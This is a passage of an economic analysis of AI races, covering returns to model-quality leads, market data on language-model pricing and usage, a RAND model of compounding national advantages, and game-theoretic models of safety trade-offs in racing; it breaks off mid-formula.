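*The Power Game* (2026), an anonymous theoretical draft, models an AI race in which households and businesses value quality differently. Households have a fixed list of everyday tasks, so they stop valuing further improvements once AI does those tasks reliably. Businesses keep gaining from higher quality because they can hand over longer and more valuable tasks as reliability rises. Companies sell some of this work repeatedly as a service, while other work earns a one-off prize for whoever solves a problem first.

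In the simplest case, a task's value is proportional to its length. If the leader can handle tasks $x$ times as long as the follower can, the leader's payoffs from the two kinds of work are

$$\text{repeated service} = \sqrt{x} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{x}}, \qquad \text{chance of a one-off prize} = \frac{x}{1+x}.$$

As $x$ doubles from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, the payoff from the repeated service rises by 0.71, 0.79 and then 0.97, so each doubling adds more than the last. The chance of winning the one-off prize rises by 17, 13 and then 9 percentage points, so each doubling adds less. At the pace METR measured, each doubling corresponds to about 3.6 months of lead. A company that sells a service would therefore gain more from each extra month of lead than from the month before, while a company that hopes to make a single discovery before its rival would gain less.

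The companies may not keep these gains. In *The Power Game*, they need chips both to train new models and to serve households, who spend a fixed total on AI. The rental price of computing doubles when training uses half of all chips and rises tenfold when it uses 90%. At 90%, the companies pay whoever owns the chips nine times as much for training as households spend on AI.

### Differing tastes and scarce chips

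The kink disappears if users disagree about which service is better. Suppose that, when the two are equal in quality, users' preferences are spread evenly from those who would pay $1 more per task for A to those who would pay $1 more for B. A one-cent price cut then wins only a few customers, so both companies can charge $2 at equal quality and make a profit.

The kink also disappears if both companies are short of chips. Suppose each can serve only 400,000 of the million tasks. Neither has a reason to undercut a rival that is already at capacity, so each charges what its service is worth. The table gives A's monthly profit in millions of dollars.

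| A's edge | Identical tastes | Differing tastes | Scarce chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.50 | 3.60 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.53 | 3.64 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 4.00 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 1.39 | 4.40 |

When users' tastes differ, returns still increase slightly, because a better service gets both a higher price and a larger share of users. When chips are scarce, returns are constant and users keep none of the surplus. A 1% edge then raises profit by about 1%, and 10% more chips would be worth almost as much to A as a 10% better model ($0.36 million compared with $0.40 million).

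### What buyers of language models do

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies prices and usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between hundreds of models, and on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Its best test of Bertrand's model comes from open-weight models, because many companies can sell access to the same one, more than 20 in some cases.

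In Bertrand's model of competition, sellers of the same AI model would all charge about the same price. But prices for a single AI model vary widely, and a seller that cuts its price by 1% sells only slightly more than 1% extra. Some of the variation reflects speed, since 14% of sellers run a model more than five times as fast as its slowest seller. The sales estimate relies on day-to-day price changes, so it would miss customers who take a month to switch. Still, if buyers don't rush to the cheapest seller of an identical model, a company with a 1% edge in quality is unlikely to win the whole market.

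Demirer and colleagues found that each extra point on a 100-point index of model capability went with a 3.9% higher price. These increases compound, so a 10-point lead goes with a 48% higher price and a 20-point lead with a 118% higher price. This is only tentative evidence of increasing returns, because the researchers warn that a point may not mean the same improvement everywhere on the index. Higher prices may also reflect higher running costs. The index by itself accounts for only about 10% of the variation in log prices.

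Whether a model is open-weight matters more. At the same score, open-weight models cost nearly 90% less than closed ones, which only their developers and chosen partners can sell. Yet open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's usage ranged from only about 25% to 45% during 2025. Either the index doesn't measure something buyers value, or buyers will pay a lot for a familiar brand, privacy or support.

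Many buyers don't need the best model. In December 2025 the best model scored above 70 on the index, but half of all usage went to models that scored 44 or less, and 90% to models that scored about 60 or less. Programmers used models close to the frontier, while people used much weaker ones for translation and role-play. This fits *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, which models a market where a cheap open-source rival attracts the users who value AI least. The premium company keeps the users who value AI most and cuts its prices for those in between.

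Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 shows the same split in late 2026. It scores 65 on the current version of the index, against a median of 40 for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Its price per token is four times the median, and it was the most expensive of 73 models to run on the index's tasks, at $26.54 each. Anthropic recommends its cheaper model, Opus 5.5, for everyday work, with Fable as an "advisor" on harder tasks, according to TechRadar's *'It feels like working with another staff-level engineer'*. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* likewise finds it not noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for "a thousand household uses". The best model's edge earns extra revenue mainly from customers with difficult problems.

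### How long the leader stays in front

The most popular model on OpenRouter usually kept its place for only a few months. Anthropic had half of all usage in early 2025, Google had just over 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI took customers from both after late August. The ten most popular models in December had about 60% of usage, and none of them existed in February. Turnover is probably higher on OpenRouter than in the wider market, because OpenRouter makes switching easy and many of its customers are start-ups.

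In any given month, at least half of the companies on Azure used a single model, and most of the others gave more than 90% of their work to one. These companies look more loyal, though a company can use one model at a time and still replace it twice a year. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet drew customers mostly from older versions, which suggests that some buyers stay with a developer even as they change models. It also means that part of a new model's revenue is money its developer would have earned anyway.

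A shorter lead earns less because the leader's margin is smaller and lasts for less time. In the market with identical tastes, suppose each month of lead makes A's service worth 10 cents more per task than B's. If A stops improving while B catches up, a three-month lead earns A $0.45 million in total, a six-month lead $1.8 million and a nine-month lead $4.05 million. Doubling the lead quadruples total profit, so there are increasing returns to a longer lead. If A instead improves as fast as B, its monthly profit stays constant while the lead lasts, and each extra month of lead adds the same amount to that monthly profit.

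Users have kept much of the benefit so far. The lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. The average price per token hardly changed in 2025, because customers moved to better models, which developers often launched at the same price as the old ones.

High revenue has not guaranteed a profit either. OpenAI lost $1.22 for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to Thoughtworks' *Is AI governance even the right conversation?*. The figure is second-hand and doesn't show whether the loss came from serving customers or from training OpenAI's next models. If it came from training, the company might be making a good profit on each sale and spending it to keep up with competitors.

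### From acceptable work to earnings

The Remote Labor Index comes closer than most tests to measuring what customers pay for. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a rate of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, against about 21% for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

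The cost of checking an AI's work affects how much more a buyer gains from a better model. Suppose a freelancer charges $100 for a project. A buyer tries an AI first, spends $15 worth of time checking the result, and hires the freelancer if the work is not good enough. Before the cost of the AI itself, Fable saves the buyer $41.30 − $15 = $26.30 per project on average, and Astra saves $21 − $15 = $6. Fable succeeds about twice as often as Astra but is worth more than four times as much. If checking were free, Fable would be worth about twice as much, and if checking cost $21, Astra would save nothing.

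Retrying the weaker model doesn't make up for its lower quality when checking is expensive. Two independent attempts by Astra would succeed 38% of the time, nearly as often as one by Fable, but the buyer would have to pay for a second check whenever the first attempt failed, and would save only about $10.70. Real attempts would succeed less often, because a model that fails at a project once will probably fail at it again.

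Anthropic could not charge the full $20.30 difference, because Fable has to compete on price with Anthropic's own cheaper Opus 5.5 as well as with OpenAI's product. The $100 is also what the project cost when only people could do it. If several companies' models become good at such projects, competition will push the price towards the cost of running the AI, and the savings will go to the buyers.

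Fable's lead is also much smaller or absent in other kinds of work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. It beats GPT-6 Astra by 69.9% to 65.5% on a coding test, and trails Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by 51.4% to 53.9% on a test of business workflows. A company that wants to automate its invoices might choose Google's model even if Fable is better at freelance projects.

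### How fast customers can change

A customer may also need years to make use of a better model. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of that transformation will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They want institutions to remove such bottlenecks, for instance by making trials faster, and they criticise people who assume that superintelligence will simply remove them.

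Kapoor and colleagues' argument is about society as a whole, but it also affects how much a lead is worth. Suppose a hospital needs two years to reorganise its work around AI, and the leading company's model becomes good enough six months before its rival's. By the time the hospital is ready, the rival's model has been good enough for 18 months. The leader earns extra only if the hospital chose its supplier at the start and finds it hard to switch. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would give the hospital many alternatives.

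A lead can last through slow drug trials, as it can through slow weapons programmes. A company whose drug enters trials six months before a rival's could still sell it for half a year without competition, which could be worth a great deal for a major drug.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI methods, the applications built on them and their adoption move at different speeds, and expected the largest economic effects to take decades. The market data give some support to this distinction. Developers on OpenRouter move to a new model within weeks, but outside a few industries the applications that turn models into finished products "remain in their infancy", according to a 2026 version of Demirer and colleagues' study, quoted in *KI ist anders*.

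If AI also speeds up adoption, the leader will have an advantage in adoption as well as quality, and its customers might pull ahead of their own competitors before the follower releases its model. For now, the customers who can adopt a better model fastest are mostly programmers, who are also the quickest to switch when a rival releases a better one.

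## When one country's economic lead feeds itself

A country can use what it earns from a short lead in AI to build a longer one. Companies with better models can spend the revenue on chips, and factories that adopt AI early produce more for the country to invest. But followers invest too, and they can copy the leader. Over the last 25 years the richest countries have grown more slowly than many developing ones, as the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) points out, so a lead in income doesn't normally produce a larger one.

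Tobias Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) examines when AGI would change that. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that feedback widens until the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter. The definition depends on whether the gap is growing, so a country 10% richer than its rival has a decisive economic advantage if its lead keeps compounding, while a country three times richer does not have one if the gap is closing.

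### The gaps

In the model, two countries or blocs produce output from capital and labour, and AI workers can do everything that people can. Output per person is

$$y = k^{\alpha}\,[X(1+\eta a)]^{1-\alpha},$$

where $k$ is capital per person, $X$ is the quality of technology, $a$ is the number of AI workers per person, and $\eta$ is how productive each of them is compared with a person. Sytsma sets $\alpha$, the share of income that goes to capital, at 0.3. Taking logarithms and subtracting the follower's income from the leader's gives

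$$\Delta y = \alpha\,\Delta\kappa + (1-\alpha)(\Delta x + \Delta z).$$

The income gap $\Delta y$ therefore comes from a capital gap $\Delta\kappa$, a technology gap $\Delta x$, and a deployment gap $\Delta z$, which measures how much more AI adds to the leader's workforce. Sytsma also tracks $\Delta h$, the gap in hardware for running AI. On this scale, 0 means parity, 0.1 means a lead of about 10%, and 4.6 means a hundredfold lead.

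Suppose the leader has three AI workers per person, the follower has one, and each is as productive as a person. Counting people and AI, the leader then has four workers per person and the follower has two. If the leader's technology is also 10% better, its workforce is 2.2 times as productive. In Sytsma's "fast" case, investors immediately supply the extra capital these workers can use, so the leader's income is also 2.2 times the follower's. In the "slow" case, it starts at 1.74 times the follower's and rises as capital builds up, closing half the remaining gap to 2.2 every 8 to 14 years.

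### How the gaps feed one another

Three equations give the yearly change in technology, deployment and hardware:

$$\frac{d\Delta x}{dt} = \phi + \lambda_x\Delta x + \beta\min(\Delta z, \Delta h)$$

$$\frac{d\Delta z}{dt} = \xi + \rho\,\Delta x + \lambda_z\Delta z - \tau\max(\Delta z - \Delta h,\,0)$$

$$\frac{d\Delta h}{dt} = \psi + \mu\,\Delta y + \lambda_h\Delta h$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Range sampled |
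|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary outside boost to the leader | 0 to 1 |
| λx | How the technology gap affects its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | The same for deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | The same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Learning from AI in use | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Better technology leads to wider use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | Income pays for hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How hard a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

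A negative $\lambda_x$ means the follower closes the technology gap by copying and by its own research. At −0.14, the gap halves in five years. A positive $\lambda_x$ means better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can catch up, so the gap widens without any contribution from the rest of the economy. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion.

In the other feedbacks, one gap widens another. Wide use of AI produces data and experience that improve the technology, and better technology leads more businesses to use it. Learning depends on the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps, because a country can't learn from AI it lacks the hardware to run. Extra income also pays for more hardware.

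Sytsma models capital's slow adjustment with a fourth equation, $d\Delta\kappa/dt = \delta(\Delta y - \Delta\kappa)$, where $\delta$ is the rate at which capital wears out, between 7% and 12% a year. When hardware is plentiful, this slow adjustment delays the growth of the income gap but can't stop a technology gap from widening, because capital does not appear in the equations for technology and deployment.

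### When wide use and better technology drive each other

Suppose hardware is plentiful, the initial boost has ended, and both the technology gap and the deployment gap would shrink if left alone. Call their decay rates $d_x = -\lambda_x$ and $d_z = -\lambda_z$. The technology gap grows when learning outweighs decay, $\beta\Delta z > d_x\Delta x$, and the deployment gap grows when $\rho\Delta x > d_z\Delta z$. Both can grow together only if

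$$\frac{d_x}{\beta} < \frac{\Delta z}{\Delta x} < \frac{\rho}{d_z},$$

and there is room for such a ratio only if

$$\beta\rho > d_x d_z.$$

The lead feeds itself when the product of the two cross-feedbacks exceeds the product of the two decay rates. Any small lead then settles into a ratio inside that range and keeps growing.

If both decay rates are 0.2 a year, their product is 0.04. With $\beta = \rho = 0.1$, the product of the feedbacks is 0.01, which is below 0.04, and the gaps shrink at a rate of 10% a year. With $\beta = \rho = 0.3$, it is 0.09, which is above 0.04, and the gaps grow at a rate of 10% a year. Even without AI that improves itself, a 10% lead in income, split evenly between technology and deployment, falls to 1.3% after 20 years in the first case and becomes a twofold lead in the second.

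### When hardware is scarce

Deployment that grows fast enough runs into a shortage of chips, data centres or electricity, and hardware then sets how much AI the leader can use. This slows the leader down, but it can also open a different loop, in which income buys hardware, hardware allows more use, use improves the technology, and better technology raises income. With fast capital, the same reasoning as before gives the condition

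$$\beta\mu > d_x(d_h - \mu).$$

The loop requires heavy investment. Sytsma interprets $\mu$ roughly as the share of GDP that a country can mobilise for AI infrastructure. If the technology and hardware gaps both decay at 0.2 a year, $\mu$ must exceed 3.3% even at the strongest learning in Sytsma's range ($\beta = 1$), and 5.7% if $\beta = 0.5$. By comparison, worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure was about 0.4% of world GDP in late 2025. The highest value of $\mu$ in Sytsma's range, 10%, represents something like wartime mobilisation.

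### Four thousand simulated races

Most of these numbers are unknown, so Sytsma drew each at random from a range, with every value equally likely, and simulated each pair of economies for 20 years. The leader gets a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, which is how long the outside boosts run at full strength before they fade, not how far ahead the leader is. An average boost lasting 12 months makes the leader's technology about 65% better than the follower's, before any feedback or decay, and the largest boost lasting 24 months makes it more than seven times better.

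The table gives the percentage of runs in which the gaps tend to close, and the percentage in which the leader becomes a hundred times richer per person within 20 years.

| Head start | Converge, fast capital | Converge, slow capital | Hundredfold, fast capital | Hundredfold, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4 | 23.6 | 45.8 | 38.8 |
| 6 months | 20.2 | 22.2 | 52.8 | 44.8 |
| 12 months | 20.6 | 20.0 | 56.6 | 45.6 |
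| 24 months | 21.6 | 20.2 | 62.0 | 58.4 |

A hundredfold gap is about as wide as the one between the United States and South Sudan in 2023, when average income per person was more than 100 times higher in the United States, according to Sytsma's *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth* (2025). To open such a gap from parity in 20 years, the leader's income has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. The Industrial Revolution widened gaps far more slowly. Britain's income per person was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026).

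In the remaining 16% to 38% of runs, the gaps are growing but have not reached a hundredfold. The leader is on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. These leads count as decisive economic advantages under Sytsma's definition, though a government might mistake such a lead for an ordinary one.

Self-accelerating technology was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, or 96%. The hardware loop produced 80 of the other runs, and the deployment loop produced two. Pure deployment loops are rare because successful ones soon run short of hardware. The 96% probably overstates the role of self-acceleration, since Sytsma counts every run with $\lambda_x$ above zero, even one with $\lambda_x = 0.01$ and a powerful hardware loop. Sytsma's online summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to the hundredfold gap of about 10 years with self-acceleration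 and 14.5 years without it. Some runs with self-acceleration took as little as three years.

### What a larger head start is worth

In this model, the feedbacks determine whether the leader pulls away, and a bigger head start only makes the result arrive sooner. The equations just add up gaps multiplied by constants, so doubling every gap and every boost would double every gap at all later dates. This remains true when hardware starts or stops limiting deployment, because the switch depends on which of two gaps is larger. The share of runs that converge therefore stays near 20% in every row of the table, while the share that reaches a hundredfold gap rises.

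With fast capital, returns to a longer head start diminish. Lengthening it from 3 to 6 months raises the chance of a hundredfold gap by 2.3 percentage points per extra month, compared with 0.6 from 6 to 12 months and 0.45 from 12 to 24. The pattern with slow capital is uneven, but each estimate comes from only 500 runs and could be off by a few percentage points.

Returns to the size of the initial lead are another matter. Suppose that by some date the feedbacks have multiplied the initial log gap by a factor $G$. Since the income ratio is $R = e^{\Delta y}$,

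$$R_{\text{later}} = (R_{\text{initial}})^G.$$

Britain and Mali fit $G = 2$, since $5^2 = 25$. The table uses $G = 0.5$ for a lead that shrinks and $G = 5$ for one that grows. $G = 5$ corresponds to the log gap growing at about 8% a year for 20 years. The last column assumes equal populations.

| Initial lead | Later ratio, G = 0.5 | Later ratio, G = 5 | Leader's share of joint income, G = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
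| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.61 | 62% |
| 20% | 1.10 | 2.49 | 71% |
| 30% | 1.14 | 3.71 | 79% |

When $G = 5$, the three steps add 0.61, 0.88 and 1.22 to the ratio, so returns to the initial lead increase. Returns increase whenever $G$ is above 1 and diminish whenever it is below 1. A decisive economic advantage therefore brings increasing returns, if the input is the initial income ratio and the output is the later ratio.

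But the leader's share of joint income rises by 12, 10 and then 7 percentage points. The formula for that share, $R^G/(R^G+1)$, is the ratio form of the contest success function with $m = G$, and its returns diminish for whichever side is ahead. If the two countries turned their incomes into armies and fought, returns would diminish faster. With Hwang's estimate of $m = 3.42$ for the Second World War, initial leads of 10%, 20% and 30% would give the leader an 84%, 96% and 99% chance of winning a battle. Feedback therefore increases the military advantage from the first 10% of an economic lead, while the third 10% adds only about 3 percentage points to the chance of winning.

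The increasing returns also depend on the gap having no upper limit. If $\lambda_x$ is 0.3 and nothing else affects the gap, a 10% lead in technology becomes sevenfold after ten years and 50-quadrillion-fold after twenty. Such numbers are hidden in Sytsma's model because its threshold treats every gap above a hundredfold the same. Sytsma accepts in a footnote that catching up could get easier as the gap widens, since the follower has more to copy. In that case, Sytsma expects the gap to level off at a "very large, but finite" size.

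It need not be very large. Let the log gap $L$ follow

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = gL\left(1-\frac{L}{L_{\max}}\right),$$

with $g$ at 8% a year as before. If the gap levels off at 2.7-fold ($L_{\max} = 1$), initial leads of 10%, 20% and 30% grow to ratios of 1.41, 1.69 and 1.90 after 20 years. The steps are 0.41, 0.28 and 0.20, so returns diminish even though the lead feeds itself. If the gap levels off at a hundredfold, the steps are 0.55, 0.64 and 0.71, and returns still increase. The shape of the payoff turns on how quickly a follower catches up from far behind, which the simulations leave out.

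### Trying to stop a runaway lead

Sytsma went back to the point in the runs with a hundredfold final gap when the leader was five times richer, and gave the follower two policies to choose from. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's technology and its supply of hardware. In its strong form, it cuts $\beta$ and $\mu$ by 30%, lowers $\lambda_x$ by 0.06, and makes hardware shortages more damaging. "Ecosystem containment" is meant to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards and rules on what governments may buy. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the policy kept the gap below a hundredfold until year 20.

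| Policy | With self-acceleration | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0 | 30.1 |
| Denial, medium | 6.2 | 67.5 |
| Denial, strong | 11.5 | 92.8 |
| Containment, weak | 0.3 | 9.6 |
| Containment, medium | 0.6 | 14.5 |
| Containment, strong | 0.8 | 19.3 |

Where strong denial failed, it delayed the hundredfold gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-acceleration and 6.9 years without.

By the time the gap is fivefold, it is already late for a follower to act. If the log gap grows at 30% a year, a 10% lead takes more than nine years to become fivefold, but only three and a half more to become a hundredfold. Strong denial that begins before then averts the hundredfold gap in about a quarter of the self-accelerating runs. Sytsma concludes that when a follower acts matters more than how hard it acts. The runs without self-acceleration don't support this very well, because strong denial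 works about equally well across a range of early starting points, while going from weak to strong denial at a fivefold gap triples the success rate.

The policy does poorly against self-acceleration partly because it is small. Positive values of $\lambda_x$ average 0.25 in the sample, so lowering them by 0.06 usually leaves them positive. A policy that halved them might do much better, but Sytsma did not test one. The 92.8% figure comes from only about 80 runs. It is also unclear how a country with a fifth of its rival's income would restrict that rival's supply of chips, unless it controlled something the rival could not make or buy elsewhere.

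The technology gap may decay faster as the years pass, which the constant decay rates do not allow for. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a later RAND report on keeping dangerous AI from untrustworthy groups, Sytsma (2026) argues that an AI capability gets cheaper to reproduce once someone has demonstrated it, so export controls delay its spread but may not contain it permanently. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) likewise predicts that most AI-driven discoveries will reach America's rivals after only a short window in which Washington can use them. A commenter on Davidson's essay for Forethought instead expects the decay to slow in an intelligence explosion, for Kokotajlo's reason that leaks would speed up less than research.

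### Where the percentages come from

The shares of runs that converge or diverge reflect the chosen parameter ranges at least as much as the world. Five eighths of the range for $\lambda_x$ lies above zero, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs had self-accelerating technology from the start. Roughly 78% of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5% of the others.

The reported 20% share of runs that converge can be reproduced without a simulation. When hardware is scarce and capital is fast, about 20% of the parameter combinations in Sytsma's ranges satisfy the condition for the gaps to close. (When hardware is plentiful, only about 5% do.) If $\lambda_x$ ranged from −0.30 to 0.10 instead of from −0.30 to 0.50, the same calculation would give 40%, and the share of runs reaching a hundredfold gap would fall from about half to less than a quarter.

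Sytsma based the upper limit of 0.50 on an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress about four times as fast. Software now improves by 1.4 log units a year, so the leader would gain an extra 4.2 a year. Sytsma then guessed that half of software progress matters for the quality of technology and that a quarter of the gain would remain after copying, which leaves 0.53.

The units also do not match. If a leader improves by 0.53 log units a year more than its follower, the log gap grows linearly, but setting $\lambda_x$ to 0.5 makes the gap compound at 50% a year. The gap grows equally fast in both cases only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. The estimate also assumes that only the leader has automated research, and the leader would lose that part of its advantage once the follower automated too. Evidence that AI speeds up research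 at one company is therefore not enough to show that $\lambda_x$ is positive between countries.

Sytsma argues that wide ranges suit a subject with so little data, and that the results show which outcomes are structurally possible rather than forecast what will happen. That is fair, and the algebra behind the loops holds whatever the ranges. The robustness checks are less reassuring. Sytsma changed the key parameters of each example scenario by 20% either way and almost always got the same kind of outcome, but a 20% change cannot turn a positive $\lambda_x$ negative. Lowering capital's share of income from 0.3 to 0.1 also made little difference, but capital's share did not drive the result.

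### Work that AI cannot do

Perfect substitution between AI and people matters because it lets a country add AI workers without diminishing returns. Sytsma defends it as a limiting case that follows from common definitions of AGI, and an appendix works out a version in which AI and human labour are imperfect substitutes. Effective labour per person then becomes

$$\left(1+(\eta a)^{\epsilon}\right)^{1/\epsilon}, \qquad \epsilon = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma},$$

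where a higher $\sigma$ means that AI replaces people more easily. Sytsma finds that extra AI adds less while people still do much of the work, but that this drag disappears as AI becomes dominant, so a decisive economic advantage remains possible.

The drag disappears only if $\sigma$ is above 1. Suppose the leader has 100 AI workers per person and the follower has one, each as productive as a person. With perfect substitution, the leader has 50 times as much effective labour as the follower, and with $\sigma = 2$ it has 30 times as much. With $\sigma = 0.5$, which would describe an economy where some essential work still needs people, the leader has less than twice as much, however many AI workers it adds. A lead in deployment would then be worth little, though the leader could still pull away through better technology, since $X$ multiplies all labour.

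Sytsma also leaves out trade between the blocs, other countries, alliances, war and the possibility that people lose control of their AI systems. Some omitted factors might widen the gap, such as skilled workers moving to the richer country. Others might threaten the leader, since a follower that saw itself falling behind for good might find allies or attack. Two of Sytsma's colleagues, David Frelinger and Karl Mueller, warn in RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026) that treating the competition as winner-takes-all draws attention away from keeping it stable.

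Sytsma acknowledges that there is no historical precedent for measuring the strengths of learning ($\beta$) and adoption ($\rho$). Deployment does differ between countries. Anthropic (2025) found that use of its Claude models rose with national income, and that Singapore used them 4.6 times as much as its population would imply and India 0.27 times. But both countries could use the same models, so a gap in use can open without a gap in technology. The figures also don't measure whether wider use later improves a country's AI.

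The economist Jason Furman gives a reason to expect adoption to respond weakly to better technology. In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *Who’ll win AI race?* (2026), he suggests that most users can increasingly get by with models well short of the best, as many buyers on OpenRouter already do. He makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second-best model may not work at all. He thinks the way businesses use AI will matter much more for the economy as a whole than who has the best model, and he expects America and China to copy each other's discoveries. If he is right, $\rho$ is small and $\lambda_x$ is negative, and a lead in the best models would fade before it could feed itself.

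## How the shape of the payoff changes the race

Rivals decide how hard to race before they know what a lead is worth, so they respond to the payoff they expect. A government that expects a small lead to become decisive has reason to spend more, take more risks and strike earlier than one that, like Furman, expects its rival to catch up.

### Spending and gambling

Suppose two equal rivals compete for a prize worth $V$. Each chooses how much to spend, and the ratio form of the contest success function turns their spending into chances of winning. Side 1 maximises

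$$\frac{x_1^m}{x_1^m + x_2^m}V - x_1.$$

Equal rivals spend the same amount $x$, so setting the derivative to zero gives $mV/4x = 1$, and each side spends $mV/4$. For a prize of 100, that is 12.5 each if $m = 0.5$, 25 if $m = 1$ and 50 if $m = 2$. The odds are even in every case, so both sides spend more in a more decisive contest and gain nothing from it. At $m = 2$ they spend the whole prize between them. Above $m = 2$ the formula fails, because each side would do better to spend nothing than to spend $mV/4$, and both have to vary their spending unpredictably.

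This spending depends on how steep the payoff is at parity, and it doesn't require increasing returns. With $m = 1$, returns diminish from the first unit of spending, yet the rivals together still spend half the value of the prize. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a race with a linear payoff, equal to a country's own capability minus a fraction of its rival's. Any country that slows down to improve safety loses ground, so both cut safety to the minimum.

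The curvature of the payoff affects whether a developer prefers a safe plan or a risky one. Suppose a developer can have a certain lead of two units, or can try an untested method that gives it a lead of four or no lead at all, with equal chances. The gamble is worth more on average than the certain lead under the convex payoffs in the table near the start (32 against 16), but less under the concave payoffs (48 against 64). A developer with an S-shaped payoff would take this gamble (45 against 30), but would not risk a certain lead of three for an even chance of one or five (55 against 70).

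Diminishing returns also favour sharing. If all of a resource is worth 100 to either rival and half of it is worth 70, each prefers half to an even chance of everything, which is worth 50. If half is worth only 30, the even chance is worth more, but each rival spends effort worth 25 on the race when $m = 1$. That leaves 25, so sharing is still better. Two equal rivals would both choose a race over an enforceable agreement only if returns increased strongly.

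*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studies a game in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development over many rounds. Unsafe development is faster, but it exposes the winner to a setback that wipes out its earnings. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game of this kind in which the winner takes 100 and companies that tie split it. Two companies that always play safe earn 59 each on average. If one switches to unsafe development, it earns 121.6 if it avoids a setback, so switching raises its expected earnings if the risk of a setback is below about 51%. A safe company with an unsafe rival earns only 5.4, so it does better by switching too if the risk is below 92%. When the risk is between 51% and 92%, neither company gains by switching alone, whether both are playing safe or both are playing unsafe.

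In the experiment, the players who turned to unsafe development were those who had fallen behind. This fits the contest success function, which is convex for a side that is far enough behind.

### Racing to the precipice

Most later work on AI races builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and $1 - e$ to everyone else, where $e$ is called "enmity", and a disaster is worth 0 to all. At $e = 1$, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

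Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. To overtake a leader with safety $s$, the second team must cut its own safety to just under $s - \Delta$, which is then also its expected payoff. Losing gives it $(1-e)s$. It therefore accepts defeat if $s \le \Delta/e$, and the leader chooses exactly that much safety:

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e} \quad \text{(or 1 if } \Delta \ge e\text{)}.$$

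At maximum enmity, a lead of 0.5 means a 50% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.2 means an 80% chance, so a closer race is more dangerous. Halving the enmity cuts the risk at a lead of 0.2 from 80% to 60%. The leader's expected payoff equals its safety, so it rises linearly with the lead until the lead equals the enmity, $e$, and then stays flat. The model has no increasing returns, but the race can still end in near-certain disaster.

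Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing teams' capabilities can make disaster more likely. Take two teams at maximum enmity whose capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and 67% if everyone knows every team's capability. With five teams, the chances are 80% and 83%. More recent work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), likewise finds that splitting an industry's resources among more developers shifts them towards speed.

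One remedy is to shrink the winner's advantage. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every team to give part of any enormous profit to good causes. If the winner pledges half, and the teams think a donation is half as bad as a disaster, enmity effectively falls by a third. With a lead of 0.2, safety then rises from 20% to 30%. This works only if the teams believe the promise, and a company that made such a profit might be powerful enough to refuse to pay.

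### Does a shared catastrophe deter anyone?

It seems obvious that a large enough catastrophe would make both sides stop. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it wouldn't, because the loser of the race suffers the catastrophe too. An AI worth $V$ costs $I$ to deploy and is safe with probability $\pi$. If it is unsafe, both sides lose $D$. The follower gets a share $S$ of the value of a safe AI, which Tan takes to be close to zero. The payoffs to leading and following are

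$$(1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I \quad \text{and} \quad S\pi V - (1-\pi)D.$$

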